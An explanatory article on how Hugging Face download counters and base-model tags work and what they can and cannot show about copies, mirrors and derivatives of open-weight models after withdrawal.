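# Download Statistics and Derivative Counts after Open-Weight Model Withdrawals

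## What withdrawal changes and what public data can measure

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Developers sometimes withdraw such a model after release, and hosting sites sometimes remove one on their own initiative. Neither step removes the copies people have already downloaded, and people re-upload some of those copies under other names. The public evidence about what happens afterwards is mainly counts of how often people download a model's files and how many modified versions other people publish. What these counts can show depends on how the model was withdrawn and which question about access one wants to answer.

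### Weights, hubs and local copies

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until a model does its task well. A large language model has billions of them, and running it means putting an encoded input through many layers of arithmetic with these weights. Anyone who has the weight files, software that implements the model's design and strong enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Hardware is often the obstacle. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that loading Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight takes at least 810 gigabytes of memory, or 11 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors.

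Most people get weights from a model hub, a website that hosts model files for download. The largest is Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million models in July 2026, and others include Civitai and ModelScope. Each Hugging Face model is stored in a repository, a folder of files with its own page, name and download counter. The repository's name combines the owner's account name with the model's title, as in bigscience/bloom-560m, so several accounts can host the same files under the same title.

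Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* says that the company's software library for running models downloads the files when a program loads a model and stores them in a cache folder on the user's machine. A setting given in Hugging Face's *Installation* guide then lets the program load the cached files without calling the hub. Such a copy keeps working after the source page is gone. Solaiman and colleagues list continued access to the same version, without depending on anyone else, among the benefits of running a model locally. They also list the corresponding risk that outsiders can monitor local use poorly or not at all. This makes measurement difficult too, because use of a local copy adds nothing to any public count.

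A licence can also require people to delete copies they already hold. Under the Llama 2 licence, Meta may terminate the agreement with a user who breaches it, and that user must then delete the model. Nothing in the weight files enforces this contractual duty, and a user who complies leaves no public trace.

People also put copies back on the hubs. A mirror is an unmodified copy of a model hosted by someone other than its official source. Hugging Face's *Next Steps* describes how a user can pick "Duplicate this model" on a repository's page and get a copy almost at once, public or private, with the original title as the default. An older version of Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* described one-step duplication only for Spaces, the hub's hosted apps, so mirroring a model then required downloading and re-uploading it. One-step duplication does not work if the owner has switched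 it off or requires an access request, but anyone who has the files can still upload them, even after the original has disappeared.

### Four kinds of derivative

A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide describes metadata fields in which uploaders can mark four kinds of derivative. OpenCSG, another model hub, has the same four in its *Model Tree* feature.

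- A quantized copy stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits per weight takes 405 gigabytes instead of 810, and eight H100s instead of 11.
- A fine-tune is a version trained further on new data, such as a general chat model after extra training on medical questions.
- An adapter is a small file of weight changes, such as one that makes an image generator draw in a particular comic-book style. Many people call it a LoRA, after low-rank adaptation, a common way of making one.
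- A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging a storytelling model and a coding model number by number.

Unlike the other derivatives, an adapter doesn't work without the original model's weights. Suppose one layer of a model has its weights in a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller tables: B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the adapted layer computes with W + BA. The adapter file holds only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, 1/256 as many as in W, so anyone using it must get W separately.

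Someone who finds only an adapter for a withdrawn model still has to get the base model elsewhere. A quantized copy, a full fine-tune or a merge contains a complete set of weights and runs on its own, so it can preserve the withdrawn model's abilities. An adapter's user can also publish a full fine-tune by permanently adding BA to W. Solaiman and colleagues note that compression can reduce performance. Further training can also weaken or remove a skill, and averaging can dilute it. Adapters belong in a separate column in a count of derivatives, because a total that includes them overstates the number of places where a newcomer could get a working model.

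Derivatives have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses public metadata on 1.86 million Hugging Face models to draw family trees. The tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1 contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 come directly from IBM's model (five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies), and the other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tunes. If IBM had deleted its repository once those two existed, developers could still have made the later generations.

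### Forms of withdrawal

An owner can end or restrict access to a repository in three ways, and the hub can do so in a fourth. The method used determines what an outside observer can still measure.

Hugging Face warns owners that deleting a repository is irreversible, but an owner who makes a repository private can switch it back at any time. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, a private repository does not appear in other users' search results, visitors to its address get a "404" (not found) error, and other users can no longer clone it. In Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.errors*, the list of error messages in the hub's software library, a single "repository not found" error covers both a name that does not exist and a private repository that the user cannot access. An observer who gets that error therefore cannot tell whether the files might come back. In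 either case, the download counter disappears with the public page, and the last figure survives only if someone recorded it beforehand.

Putting the model behind an access request, which the hub calls gating, leaves much more visible. The public page stays up with its licence terms. Hugging Face tells visitors on the file page of a gated Llama 2 repository that they can list the files but not access them. The field for last month's downloads also stays. It appears on another gated Llama 2 page, Hugging Face's *You need to agree to share your contact information*, but is blank there because the hub does not track that repository's downloads. Whether gating amounts to withdrawal depends on how the owner handles requests. Under automatic approval, a new user gets access to the files after sharing a username and email address. An owner who reviews requests by hand can reject them all, and the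 page will look much the same.

When the hub itself disables a repository, which is a platform removal, the address still works but leads to a notice. One such page, Hugging Face's *Access to this model has been disabled*, cites a breach of the content policy. A second page with the same heading cites the terms of service and keeps part of the uploader's description. A third, which is a file page, cites a request from the company Stability AI over alleged intellectual property and lists no files. None of the three shows a download figure. Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide explains how to report a repository but does not cover what disabling does to the files or the counter, so the hub may still hold both. Hugging Face's library has a separate error for disabled repositories, but defines it as disabling by the *author*, which does not match these three cases. Anyone who checks repositories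 by program therefore usually needs the notice to tell who disabled one.

| Form | Who acts | What a visitor finds | Files | Download counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Owner | "Not found" error | Gone from the repository for good | Gone with the page |
| Switch to private | Owner | "Not found" error | Open only to the owner or the owner's organisation | Hidden with the page |
| Access request | Owner | Page, licence terms, file list | Open to approved users | Field stays on the page |
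| Disabling | Hub | Notice with a reason, sometimes the description | Closed to visitors | Absent from the pages above |

### Availability, flow and stock

People who ask whether a withdrawal "worked" may have any of three questions in mind. Availability is whether a newcomer can still obtain the model from anywhere. Flow is the number of copies that people newly obtain in a given period. Stock is the number of copies that people hold at a given time, which approximates the number of holders, though one person may keep several copies. Flow and stock obey a simple identity:

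stock at the end of a month = stock at the start + copies obtained − copies discarded

Withdrawal directly affects only new downloads from the official source. People can still get copies from mirrors or through private exchange, and each holder decides whether to discard their copy.

Availability, flow and stock can move in different directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose people hold 10,000 copies of a model, obtain 1,000 more each month and discard 200. The owner deletes the repository, but one public mirror remains. Over the next month, 300 people download the model from the mirror, and holders again discard 200 copies. Availability has not changed, since a newcomer can still get the model. Flow has dropped by 70 percent, while stock has risen from 10,000 to 10,100. In the following month the mirror disappears and nobody passes copies on privately. Availability and flow both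 fall to zero, yet 9,900 copies remain, and at 200 discarded a month they would last more than four years. Someone watching only the official counter would have seen 1,000 downloads a month until the page disappeared.

Availability in this sense is also narrower than what Solaiman and colleagues call access, which includes the hardware, money and skill a person needs to use a released model. At their price of about $25,000 per processor, the eight H100s needed to run the 8-bit Llama 3.1 405B cost about $200,000, not including the server. A smaller quantized copy can widen access without changing availability.

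Of the three, availability is the easiest to confirm from public data. A researcher can try the official address, search the hubs for the model's title, and follow the base-model tag, an optional field in which uploaders name the model a derivative came from. Finding one complete, publicly accessible copy proves that the model is still available. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is unavailable, because a mirror may have a new title. A mirror may also be missing from the original's list of derivatives, since the tag's four relationship types do not include "unmodified copy".

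The main public source for flow is the download counter, which rises with each request for certain files, under rules set out in Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that the company's download figures are not deduplicated by user, so they measure requests rather than people. Organisations on paid plans can export daily figures for their own repositories, and those on the top plan can buy request-level logs with scrambled user and network identifiers, from which they could estimate unique downloaders. Outsiders can get neither the exports nor the logs. Each mirror has its own counter, so estimating flow after a withdrawal requires finding the mirrors and adding up their figures.

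Figures from before a withdrawal can survive if somebody copied them before the page was removed. The dataset behind *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) holds recent and all-time downloads, creation dates and base-model tags for models on the hub up to 11 March 2025. Laufer and colleagues have also published their dataset. Such snapshots can provide a pre-withdrawal figure for a model that was later removed, but a single snapshot cannot show whether downloads were rising or falling.

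No public source measures the stock of surviving copies. An all-time download total is not a reliable upper or lower bound, because it counts repeated downloads by the same user, misses copies shared outside the hub, and never falls when someone deletes a copy. Public repositories provide a more reliable minimum, though private repositories and home computers may hold many times as many copies. Each public repository with a complete set of the original weights is at least one surviving copy, and a new quantized copy made directly from the original shows that its maker had the weights at the time. Laufer and colleagues found Hugging Face's creation dates accurate for uploads after 2 March 2022, so a researcher can separate such repositories created before a withdrawal from those created after it.

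## How downloads are counted

Hugging Face counts a download when its servers receive a request for one of a few designated files in a repository. The total therefore depends on which files those are, what software people use and how often that software contacts the servers. Researchers who want to measure download rates before and after a withdrawal have to start from these totals, and they clean them in quite different ways.

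### The basic rule

A language model's repository usually contains many files. The weights alone may fill dozens, sometimes in more than one format. If every file counted, fetching a model split into 30 parts would count as 30 downloads. Hugging Face avoids this by counting only requests for what it calls query files. In most repositories the query file is config.json, a short list of settings, such as the number of layers, that software reads before it loads the weights.

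The company's servers count downloads as they serve files, so the user's computer sends no separate report. GET and HEAD requests count equally. A GET request fetches a file, while a HEAD request fetches only information about the file, such as its size or version.

Because HEAD requests count as downloads, a single copy of a model can be counted many times. According to Hugging Face's *Integrate your library with the Hub*, the hub's download function guarantees that the file it returns from the local cache is up to date. It has to contact the hub to do that. A researcher who downloads a model once and restarts the program every morning can therefore raise the counter every morning without obtaining anything new. If the program runs offline from the cache, the counter doesn't change.

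Hugging Face has kept this basic rule since at least October 2024, but some details have changed. The default query files in October 2024 were config.json, config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml, and by August 2026 the list also included params.json. A software library's developers can replace the defaults with their own rule. For models made with Nvidia's NeMo toolkit, for example, the hub counts requests for files ending in .nemo. Hugging Face warns developers that if loading a model takes three files, their rule must count only one of them, or the total will be too high. Two models with identical use can have different counts because they belong to different libraries.

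*8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the rule more loosely, defining a download as any web request to the place where a model's files are stored. Under Hugging Face's own rule, fetching only the weight files from an ordinary repository does not increase its download count.

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently from model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all requests from one IP address for a dataset's files within five minutes count as a single download. Before September 2024, the hub counted calls to its dataset-loading function, not manual downloads. Dataset figures from before and after that month therefore measure different things, and neither can be compared directly with model figures.

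### GGUF files and image generators

GGUF is a format that packs a model into a self-contained file, and many programs for running models on home computers use it. Quantized copies often come in this format. One repository may offer the same model at eight levels of precision, each in its own file, and most visitors download only the one that fits their machine. Because GGUF isn't tied to a single library, Hugging Face counts requests for every GGUF file. Someone who clones the whole repository therefore adds one download per file, an overcount that the company acknowledges.

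Download counts for an original model and its GGUF copies are hard to compare. Software that loads the original may check config.json at every start, while a saved GGUF file can run for a year without contacting the hub. If a withdrawal led users to switch from the original to GGUF copies, the combined count could fall even if the number of people who had the model stayed the same.

Image generators built for Hugging Face's diffusers library need a special rule because people obtain them in two ways. A program that uses the library first requests model_index.json, a list of the model's components, and then fetches the weights of each component from its own folder. People who use a graphical program such as Automatic1111 usually download one large weight file from the top level of the repository by hand. Hugging Face's filter counts a request if it is for one of these:

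- model_index.json
- a file at the top level whose name ends in .safetensors, .ckpt or .bin, all of which are formats for weights

Weight files inside folders don't count, so loading the model through the library adds one download. Fetching a single top-level file by hand also adds one. Cloning a repository with four top-level weight files adds five downloads, one for each weight file and one for model_index.json. The filter also covers adapters, which usually consist of one top-level file.

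### A worked example

Download counts can vary widely depending on what is counted, as a hypothetical GGUF repository with eight files shows. In one month, three users request files from it. One person clones all eight files. An automated job requests one file 50 times a day for 30 days. An office downloads one file once and copies it internally, so that 200 machines have it in total.

| User | Raw count | One download per user per day | Machines holding the model |
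|---|---|---|---|
| Person who clones the repository | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Automated job | 1,500 | 30 | 1 |
| Office | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Total | 1,509 | 32 | 202 |

The hub would show 1,509 downloads. More than 99 percent would come from the job, which accounts for one of the 202 machines, and only one download would come from the office, which has nearly all the machines. Counting each user at most once a day would reduce the total to 32, most of it still from the job. The five-minute rule for datasets would reduce the total only to 1,502 if the job spread its requests evenly, because they would arrive about 29 minutes apart and each would count.

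If the job's owner switches to another model, the next month's count falls sharply, even though all the office's machines still have their copies. Someone who saw only the counter might conclude that interest in the model had vanished. They could make the same mistake after a withdrawal if most of the earlier downloads came from a few automated jobs that then broke or moved to a mirror.

### The monthly and all-time counters

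Hugging Face keeps two download counts for each model. The one on the model's page covers the last 30 days, and the other covers the whole period since the repository was created. API requests must name the all-time field, which otherwise usually comes back empty, according to a reply in the forum thread *Model download statistics*. Neither count is broken down by date, so an outsider who wants a model's downloads for a particular week must have recorded the count at the time.

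The 30-day figure reacts slowly. Suppose a model has had 100 downloads a day for months when its owner restricts access, and all counted requests stop. The page shows 3,000 on the day of the restriction, 2,000 ten days later, and zero only after 30 days. Day by day, the figure changes according to this rule:

change since yesterday = downloads on the newest day − downloads on the day that has just left the window

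A fall in the 30-day count can mean that an unusually busy day a month ago has dropped out of the window, even if downloads today are normal. A count taken ten days after a restriction covers the 20 days before it and the ten days after.

Subtracting one all-time figure from a later one avoids the overlap. For example, subtracting the total on the day of the restriction from the total ten days later gives the downloads for exactly those ten days. This works only if Hugging Face does not revise past totals, and it revised them in 2026.

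### Why some repositories show no downloads

A model can show zero downloads even when people have downloaded it. The simplest cause is that the repository lacks a recognised query file. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, an uploader reports that people fetched a model by direct link or through the hub's Python library without raising its counter. The uploader then added a dummy config.yaml, and requests for that file did count.

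Wrong metadata can have the same effect. *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* describes two models whose counters had stayed at zero since their upload in July. Both repositories contained a query file, config.json. Hugging Face's support staff traced the problem to a tag, "colpali", and the counts appeared correctly once the owner removed it. Tags can determine which library's counting rule applies, so a mirror with correctly copied files but wrong tags may show no downloads.

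A model can also show downloads when nobody has used it. In an older thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why an unused private model showed about 11 downloads. Someone replied that the hub's hosted service for trying out models raised the counter when it loaded them, and promised to look into excluding those loads. Eleven extra downloads hardly matter for a model with thousands, but they might be the entire count for an obscure mirror.

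### What publishers can see

A publisher could settle many of these questions with the request-level logs that Hugging Face sells to organisations on its top plan. Besides the scrambled user or network identifier, each line records the time, the type of request, the server's response, the country and region, and the requesting software. The publisher could discard HEAD requests, separate partial transfers from complete ones and group requests by program. In the worked example, the logs would show that 1,500 of the 1,509 downloads came from one source, while the ordinary export of daily totals would show only a steady 50 downloads a day with a few extra.

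Publishers get logs only for repositories in their own organisation. A developer that withdraws a model can study requests to the official repository from before the withdrawal, but not requests to a mirror in someone else's account. The mirror's owner could buy the logs, though a hobbyist is unlikely to have the required plan.

Organisations that download models get even less detail about their own activity. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* describes a page where administrators can see how many bytes each member has downloaded and when they last did so. The page doesn't record which repositories or files they fetched, and the hub keeps the underlying measurements for 90 days. A company that wanted to know whether its staff had copies of a withdrawn model would have to search its own machines.

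### Counting each user once a day

The largest study of Hugging Face downloads, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), uses the company's internal records to assemble weekly figures from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, so the team could count each user at most once a day, which outsiders can't do. Under this rule, a script that loads a model a thousand times in an afternoon adds one download, but a script that runs every day still adds 365 a year.

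The team then dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, to leave out models that hardly anyone but their developer uses. That left 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models and 97.6 percent of all downloads. The loss is negligible for a study of the whole ecosystem but could be serious for a study of withdrawals, because little-known mirrors would probably be among the million or so discarded repositories. The repository in the worked example, downloaded by 202 machines, would also be dropped if the threshold applied to its 32 deduplicated downloads.

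Estimates of how many models have fewer than 200 downloads differ widely between sources. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), citing Hugging Face's summer 2026 review, reports in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) that 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The hub then had 2.96 million public models, so roughly 426,000 had at least 200, half as many as Longpre and colleagues had found a year earlier on a smaller hub. New uploads with few downloads would lower the share of models at or above 200 but not their number, and mass deletions on that scale seem unlikely. The two counts probably rest on different definitions or on revised data, so the difference is not reliable evidence of a trend.

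Even after these steps, models from before 2023 had an implausibly large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to old automated software that keeps loading models nobody really uses. Their example is OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022. The developers of vLLM, a program for serving language models, use it in automated tests of their code, and each test can download the model again. To reduce this effect, Longpre and colleagues applied what they call a rolling window filter to many of their results, counting only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

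The filter is reasonable for measuring the popularity of new models, since better or more efficient versions usually appear within a year, but it can mislead after a withdrawal. Suppose a developer withdraws a model two years after release, and a user uploads a mirror the next day. The filter excludes the original's second year of downloads but counts the mirror's first year in full, because the mirror has a new creation date. The old model then appears to have suddenly become popular. This is how copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, came to rank among the most downloaded "new" models of 2024–25.

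Longpre and colleagues included only models that were public when they collected the data, which is a more basic problem for studying withdrawals. If an owner had deleted a model or made it private by then, its entire download history is missing, even for the years when it was public. The dataset can therefore show a surviving mirror's growth but omit the original it replaced. Gated models are less of a problem because their pages remain public.

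Longpre and colleagues call downloads at best a proxy for real use, and recommend their figures for broad trends and relative popularity, not precise numbers. They also warn that their live dashboard gives slightly different results from the paper because it relies on public counts without the daily limit per user. But the gap can look much larger. In the paper, Chinese developers account for 17.1 percent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, while Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), using the dashboard's data, put the Chinese share at over 45 percent of the 2025 downloads they examined. They used a different period and possibly a different set of models, so the whole gap can't be attributed to repeat downloads. Still, someone who compared a "before" figure from the paper with an "after" figure from the dashboard could wrongly conclude that there had been a dramatic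 change.

### Filtering spikes and taking daily snapshots

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. Lambert and Brand don't have daily user-level data, so they use the raw download counts and try to remove the worst anomalies. Hugging Face gave them historical figures for six leading developers from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Since early July 2025, they have also run a program that records the all-time download counter of every public model once a day.

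For the historical data, Lambert and Brand used an outlier test based on the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data. Suppose a model gets between 800 and 1,200 downloads on the middle half of all days, a range of 400. In its usual form, the test adds a multiple of that range to the upper figure, so with a multiple of 2.5 it flags any day with more than 2,200 downloads. Lambert and Brand left models without such spikes unfiltered. They say the test greatly improved the historical data, which had large swings that they couldn't explain.

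An outlier test considers only the size of a spike, and a withdrawal can produce a real one. If a developer announced that a model would disappear in a week, thousands of people might hurry to save copies, and the test could discard the days when the number of copies grew fastest. A broken script that requests config.json all night would look the same in the counts. Telling the two apart requires request-level logs, or at least a check of what happened that day.

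The filter also covers only data from before August 2025. From then on, Lambert and Brand add up unfiltered monthly differences and attach them to the filtered history. This keeps the cumulative line continuous, but an increase from early to late 2025 may partly reflect the end of filtering. A before-and-after comparison is safer if both periods fall on the same side of the August 2025 change.

Daily snapshots are especially useful for studying withdrawals because a program that has been recording all public models since July 2025 should hold the last figures for any model withdrawn since then. Lambert and Brand publish the list of models they track. In August 2026, Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, also launched a dashboard that updates download totals daily by country and organisation (*Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*). These totals can reveal a change at a developer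 with few models, but would hide the removal of one minor model from a company with dozens.

Raw totals also favour small models. Lambert and Brand observe that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and more common in automated tests. They therefore propose a Relative Adoption Metric, which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

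RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads model m has accumulated t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest figure at the same age among the leading models in m's size group b. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after seven days. The tenth-highest figure for models with one to five billion weights was about 24,000, which gives a score of 6.97. By day 60 its downloads had risen to 6.3 million, but its score had fallen to 4.09 because the comparison models' downloads had grown proportionally faster.

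If a developer withdrew a model after ten days, the seven-day score would show whether interest had been unusually high for a model of that size, but not how many people kept a copy. Any automated requests in the raw counts also affect the score, though comparing models of similar size should cancel out some of that effect.

The remaining noise is easiest to see among the largest models. In Lambert and Brand's May 2026 figures, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B has 20.6 million downloads and the version tuned for conversation has 3.9 million. At 16 bits per weight, one copy of either needs 11 H100 processors. If each of the 20.6 million downloads came from a separate user running the model at that precision, they would need about 227 million H100s in total. People can download a model without running it, or quantize it to run on less hardware, but most of the counted requests surely came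 from repeated checks and automated jobs.

Lambert and Brand acknowledge that automated tests and bots inflate the totals, particularly for small models and for those whose unusual design makes them useful test cases. They also note that the totals miss some use, since a large company may download a model once and serve thousands of people from its own cache, and traffic through other hubs such as ModelScope isn't counted. They still argue that the main trends hold, because all the usage data available to them correlate strongly with Hugging Face downloads.

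Their figures for Meta's Llama family are a reason for caution. On OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to hosted models, Llama's share of the text processed by leading open models fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied data only for the ten most used open models each month, so zero means no Llama model was in the top ten. Llama's cumulative downloads on Hugging Face still rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026. Users outside OpenRouter may account for many of these downloads, but the count didn't reflect Llama's decline on OpenRouter.

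Published totals for the same models can also conflict. Praas and colleagues report more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025, more than Lambert and Brand's cumulative total for the whole Llama family as of March 2026. Differences in outlier filtering, choice of repositories and treatment of derivatives could all contribute to the gap. A study of a withdrawal should therefore take all its figures from one source and one method.

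### When the counters themselves change

An all-time total should never go down, but in June 2026 several did. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user who had been recording the counters daily posted these readings:

| Model | 8 June 2026 | 13 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
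| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

None of the three repositories had been renamed or gone offline in the meantime. A Hugging Face employee later replied that the company knew about the issue and was working on it, but gave no cause. Other participants suggested possible causes, such as a new bot filter, a correction of old data or a bug. One pointed to a June 2025 forum discussion in which staff had acknowledged a bug in how both the 30-day and all-time figures were updated.

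The revision was larger than the table suggests, because people presumably kept downloading Qwen3.5-4B during those five days and the new downloads offset part of the drop. If there were 500,000 new downloads, the revision removed about 2.2 million, not 1.7 million. Outsiders can't separate new downloads from the revision. The most detailed reply in the thread therefore recommends recording a negative difference as a revision and leaving the number of new downloads for that day blank instead of entering zero.

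Blank days don't solve the problem entirely, because a smaller revision can still leave a positive difference. If a model gains 10,000 downloads on a day when Hugging Face removes 6,000 old ones, the counter rises by 4,000 and nothing looks wrong. Any series built by subtracting all-time totals, including the recent part of Lambert and Brand's, is open to this error.

A change in how downloads are counted could also lower the monthly figures of many models at once. If downloads of many unrelated models fell by 30 percent in the same month, a counting change would be a more likely explanation than a sudden loss of interest in all of them. The effect of a withdrawal or access restriction in that month would be hard to judge from one model's download count alone.

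Comparison with similar models can correct for such a break, at least roughly. Say a developer restricts access to a model at the start of a month, and its monthly downloads fall from 100,000 to 56,000. Meanwhile, downloads of comparable models that remained freely available fall by 30 percent. The expected figure without the restriction is then about 70,000, so the restriction accounts for a fall of about 14,000, or 20 percent, rather than the full 44 percent. This correction assumes that the change in counting affected all the models equally. If Hugging Face had started to filter out automated requests, for example, small models popular in software tests would lose far more downloads than large ones.

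### Other hubs

Civitai, ModelScope and Ollama each keep their own counts. Civitai, which mainly hosts image generators and their adapters, shows downloads for each model and for its individual versions. ModelScope, a hub that Alibaba launched, shows a download figure on each model's page. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a library that lists "pulls", its term for fetching a model.

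A download from one of these services' storage doesn't raise the counter on Hugging Face. If a model disappeared from Hugging Face and its users moved to ModelScope, the Hugging Face figures would show only the loss. Adding the counts together would not fix this, because a pull on Ollama, a download of one version on Civitai and a request for config.json on Hugging Face are different events. It is more useful to track each service separately, because a rise on one soon after a withdrawal from another may show where some of the demand went.

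## How quantized copies, fine-tunes and merges are counted

Counts of derivatives on Hugging Face depend on the base-model tags that uploaders add to their models. About three-quarters of repositories have no usable tag, so researchers have also developed ways to infer a model's origin from its weights.

### From the tag to the model tree

The base-model tag, in the metadata at the top of a repository's README file, names one parent repository or, for a merge, several. Hugging Face infers which of the four types of derivative the model is, unless the uploader sets the type. The hub displays these links as a model tree, with the number of derivatives of each type. The filters announced in Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026) let a visitor hide all derivatives or list only one type, such as quantized copies, across the whole hub.

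The tree counts each repository once, however many files it contains. Eight files that offer a model at different levels of precision therefore count as one quantized copy if they share a repository, and as eight if each has its own.

Edits to the tags change the counts even when nobody makes a new model. In August 2024, davanstrien, a Hugging Face employee, proposed adding the tag to someone else's quantized copy so that it would join the tree, and the owner agreed (*Add base_model metadata*). Snider and Virgil corrected the tag of a fine-tune that its repository had listed as a quantized copy (*docs*). Another Hugging Face employee, victor, proposed deleting a tag that listed a model as its own parent, which had broken its tree (*remove base_model*). Researchers should therefore date a derivative by its repository's creation date, not the day it appeared in the tree.

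### When the parent disappears or changes its name

Each tag is text in the derivative's own README, so it remains after the parent model is removed. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an example. According to a note on ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archival copy, the company Runway took down the original page, runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5. In July 2026, the page for iamkaikai's *BASQUIAT-LORA*, an adapter for that model, still named the Runway repository as its base. Its sample code also still loaded the base model from there, so a new user would have to replace the address with that of a mirror.

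The number of derivatives can also remain visible after the parent is removed. In August 2026 the tree on Refiners' *Stable Diffusion 1.5* page listed the model as one of 2,755 adapters. The repository's README, 1aurent's *Stable Diffusion 1.5*, listed the removed Runway repository as the parent in May 2025. If nobody changed the tag in between, the hub was still counting thousands of derivatives under a parent that no longer had a page, and the total could be read from any derivative's page. Types can also be assigned loosely. The Refiners model is a text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, but 1aurent's README sets its type to "adapter" by hand.

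A tag doesn't prove that a derivative exists. In August 2026, whosouravsharma's *diffusiondb-sd15-lora* listed the Runway repository as its base, but according to its page, training had not yet begun. A count of tagged adapters would include it, although it held no trained weights.

Once a mirror becomes well known, later derivatives may name the mirror, the original or both. austin-k-wang's *DiffusionLAIR SD1.5*, a fine-tune, lists the Runway repository as its base model and a second repository as the "current base-model mirror". Its model tree shows 397 fine-tunes, but it is unclear which of the two parents they belong to. A researcher should look up both names and remove duplicates, since a derivative that lists two parents can appear in two trees. Some copies appear in neither tree, and flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes its repository as a mirror of the Runway model,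 but the page has no model tree.

Renaming causes fewer problems at first. Hugging Face lets owners rename a repository or move it between a personal account and an organisation. When Wang worried about existing links in *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded*, a reply explained that the hub redirects the old address to the new one. According to SC Media, the redirect stops working if the old account is deleted and someone else registers its name and uploads a model with the same title. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* warns that outsiders can re-register the names of deleted models in the same way. Old tags could then lead to an unrelated model, so anyone counting derivatives by name should check who now owns the parent's address.

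*Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* uses a March 2025 snapshot that records the type of each derivative. Later edits can't affect the snapshot, so for models withdrawn since then, a researcher can use it to count the tagged derivatives of each type before the withdrawal.

### How many repositories have a tag

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the most recent large count in *TensorDex*. They were designing a storage system for model hubs and needed to know which models were related. They examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable base-model data for 25.8 percent. The data was missing for 54.3 percent of the most downloaded fifth of models and for more than 88 percent of those below the 40th percentile of downloads. Lan and colleagues add that existing tags are often wrong, because users copy metadata from other repositories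 or edit it carelessly.

The share of models tagged with a base model was higher in earlier counts, when the hub was smaller. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, an undated tool, lists 336,632 models with base-model information and 550,293 without, so 38 percent were tagged. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found tags on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6 percent. Since the first of these counts, the number of tagged models has roughly doubled, but the hub has tripled in size. Part of the fall may be due to different definitions, since Lan and colleagues counted only data they could use.

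It is tempting to correct for missing tags by dividing by one of these rates. Suppose a withdrawn model has 100 tagged derivatives. The answer then depends on which rate one picks:

| Rate taken from | Share with usable data | Estimated derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Most downloaded fifth | 45.7% | 219 |
| All repositories | 25.8% | 388 |
| Below the 40th percentile | Under 12% | More than 833 |

None of the three estimates is sound, because the calculation needs the share of derivatives that have a tag, and Lan and colleagues measured the share of all repositories. A model trained from scratch has no parent to name, and an empty or experimental repository may have none either. If 258 of 1,000 repositories have tags and 400 of the others are not derivatives, there are 600 derivatives, 43 percent of them tagged, and the 100 tagged derivatives scale to 233. If 700 of the others are not derivatives,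 the tagged share is 86 percent and the estimate falls to 116.

Lan and colleagues also report that fine-tuned models made up 99.6 percent of the hub's models by 2025. If so, almost every untagged repository would be a derivative, and the hub-wide estimate would fall only from 388 to 386. But tags cover only a quarter of the hub, so the figure depends on how one classifies the rest. Even a correct hub-wide rate would be an average over millions of models, and a single family could differ from it if most of its derivatives came from software that fills in the tag automatically or from hobbyists who never do. The download percentiles don't solve this, because they describe the popularity of the derivatives, not the parent.

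Checking a random sample would give a better estimate. If a search for the withdrawn model's name returned 500 untagged repositories, and 30 of 50 chosen at random were derivatives, then about 300 of the 500 would be derivatives. This count would exclude any derivatives that don't mention the name.

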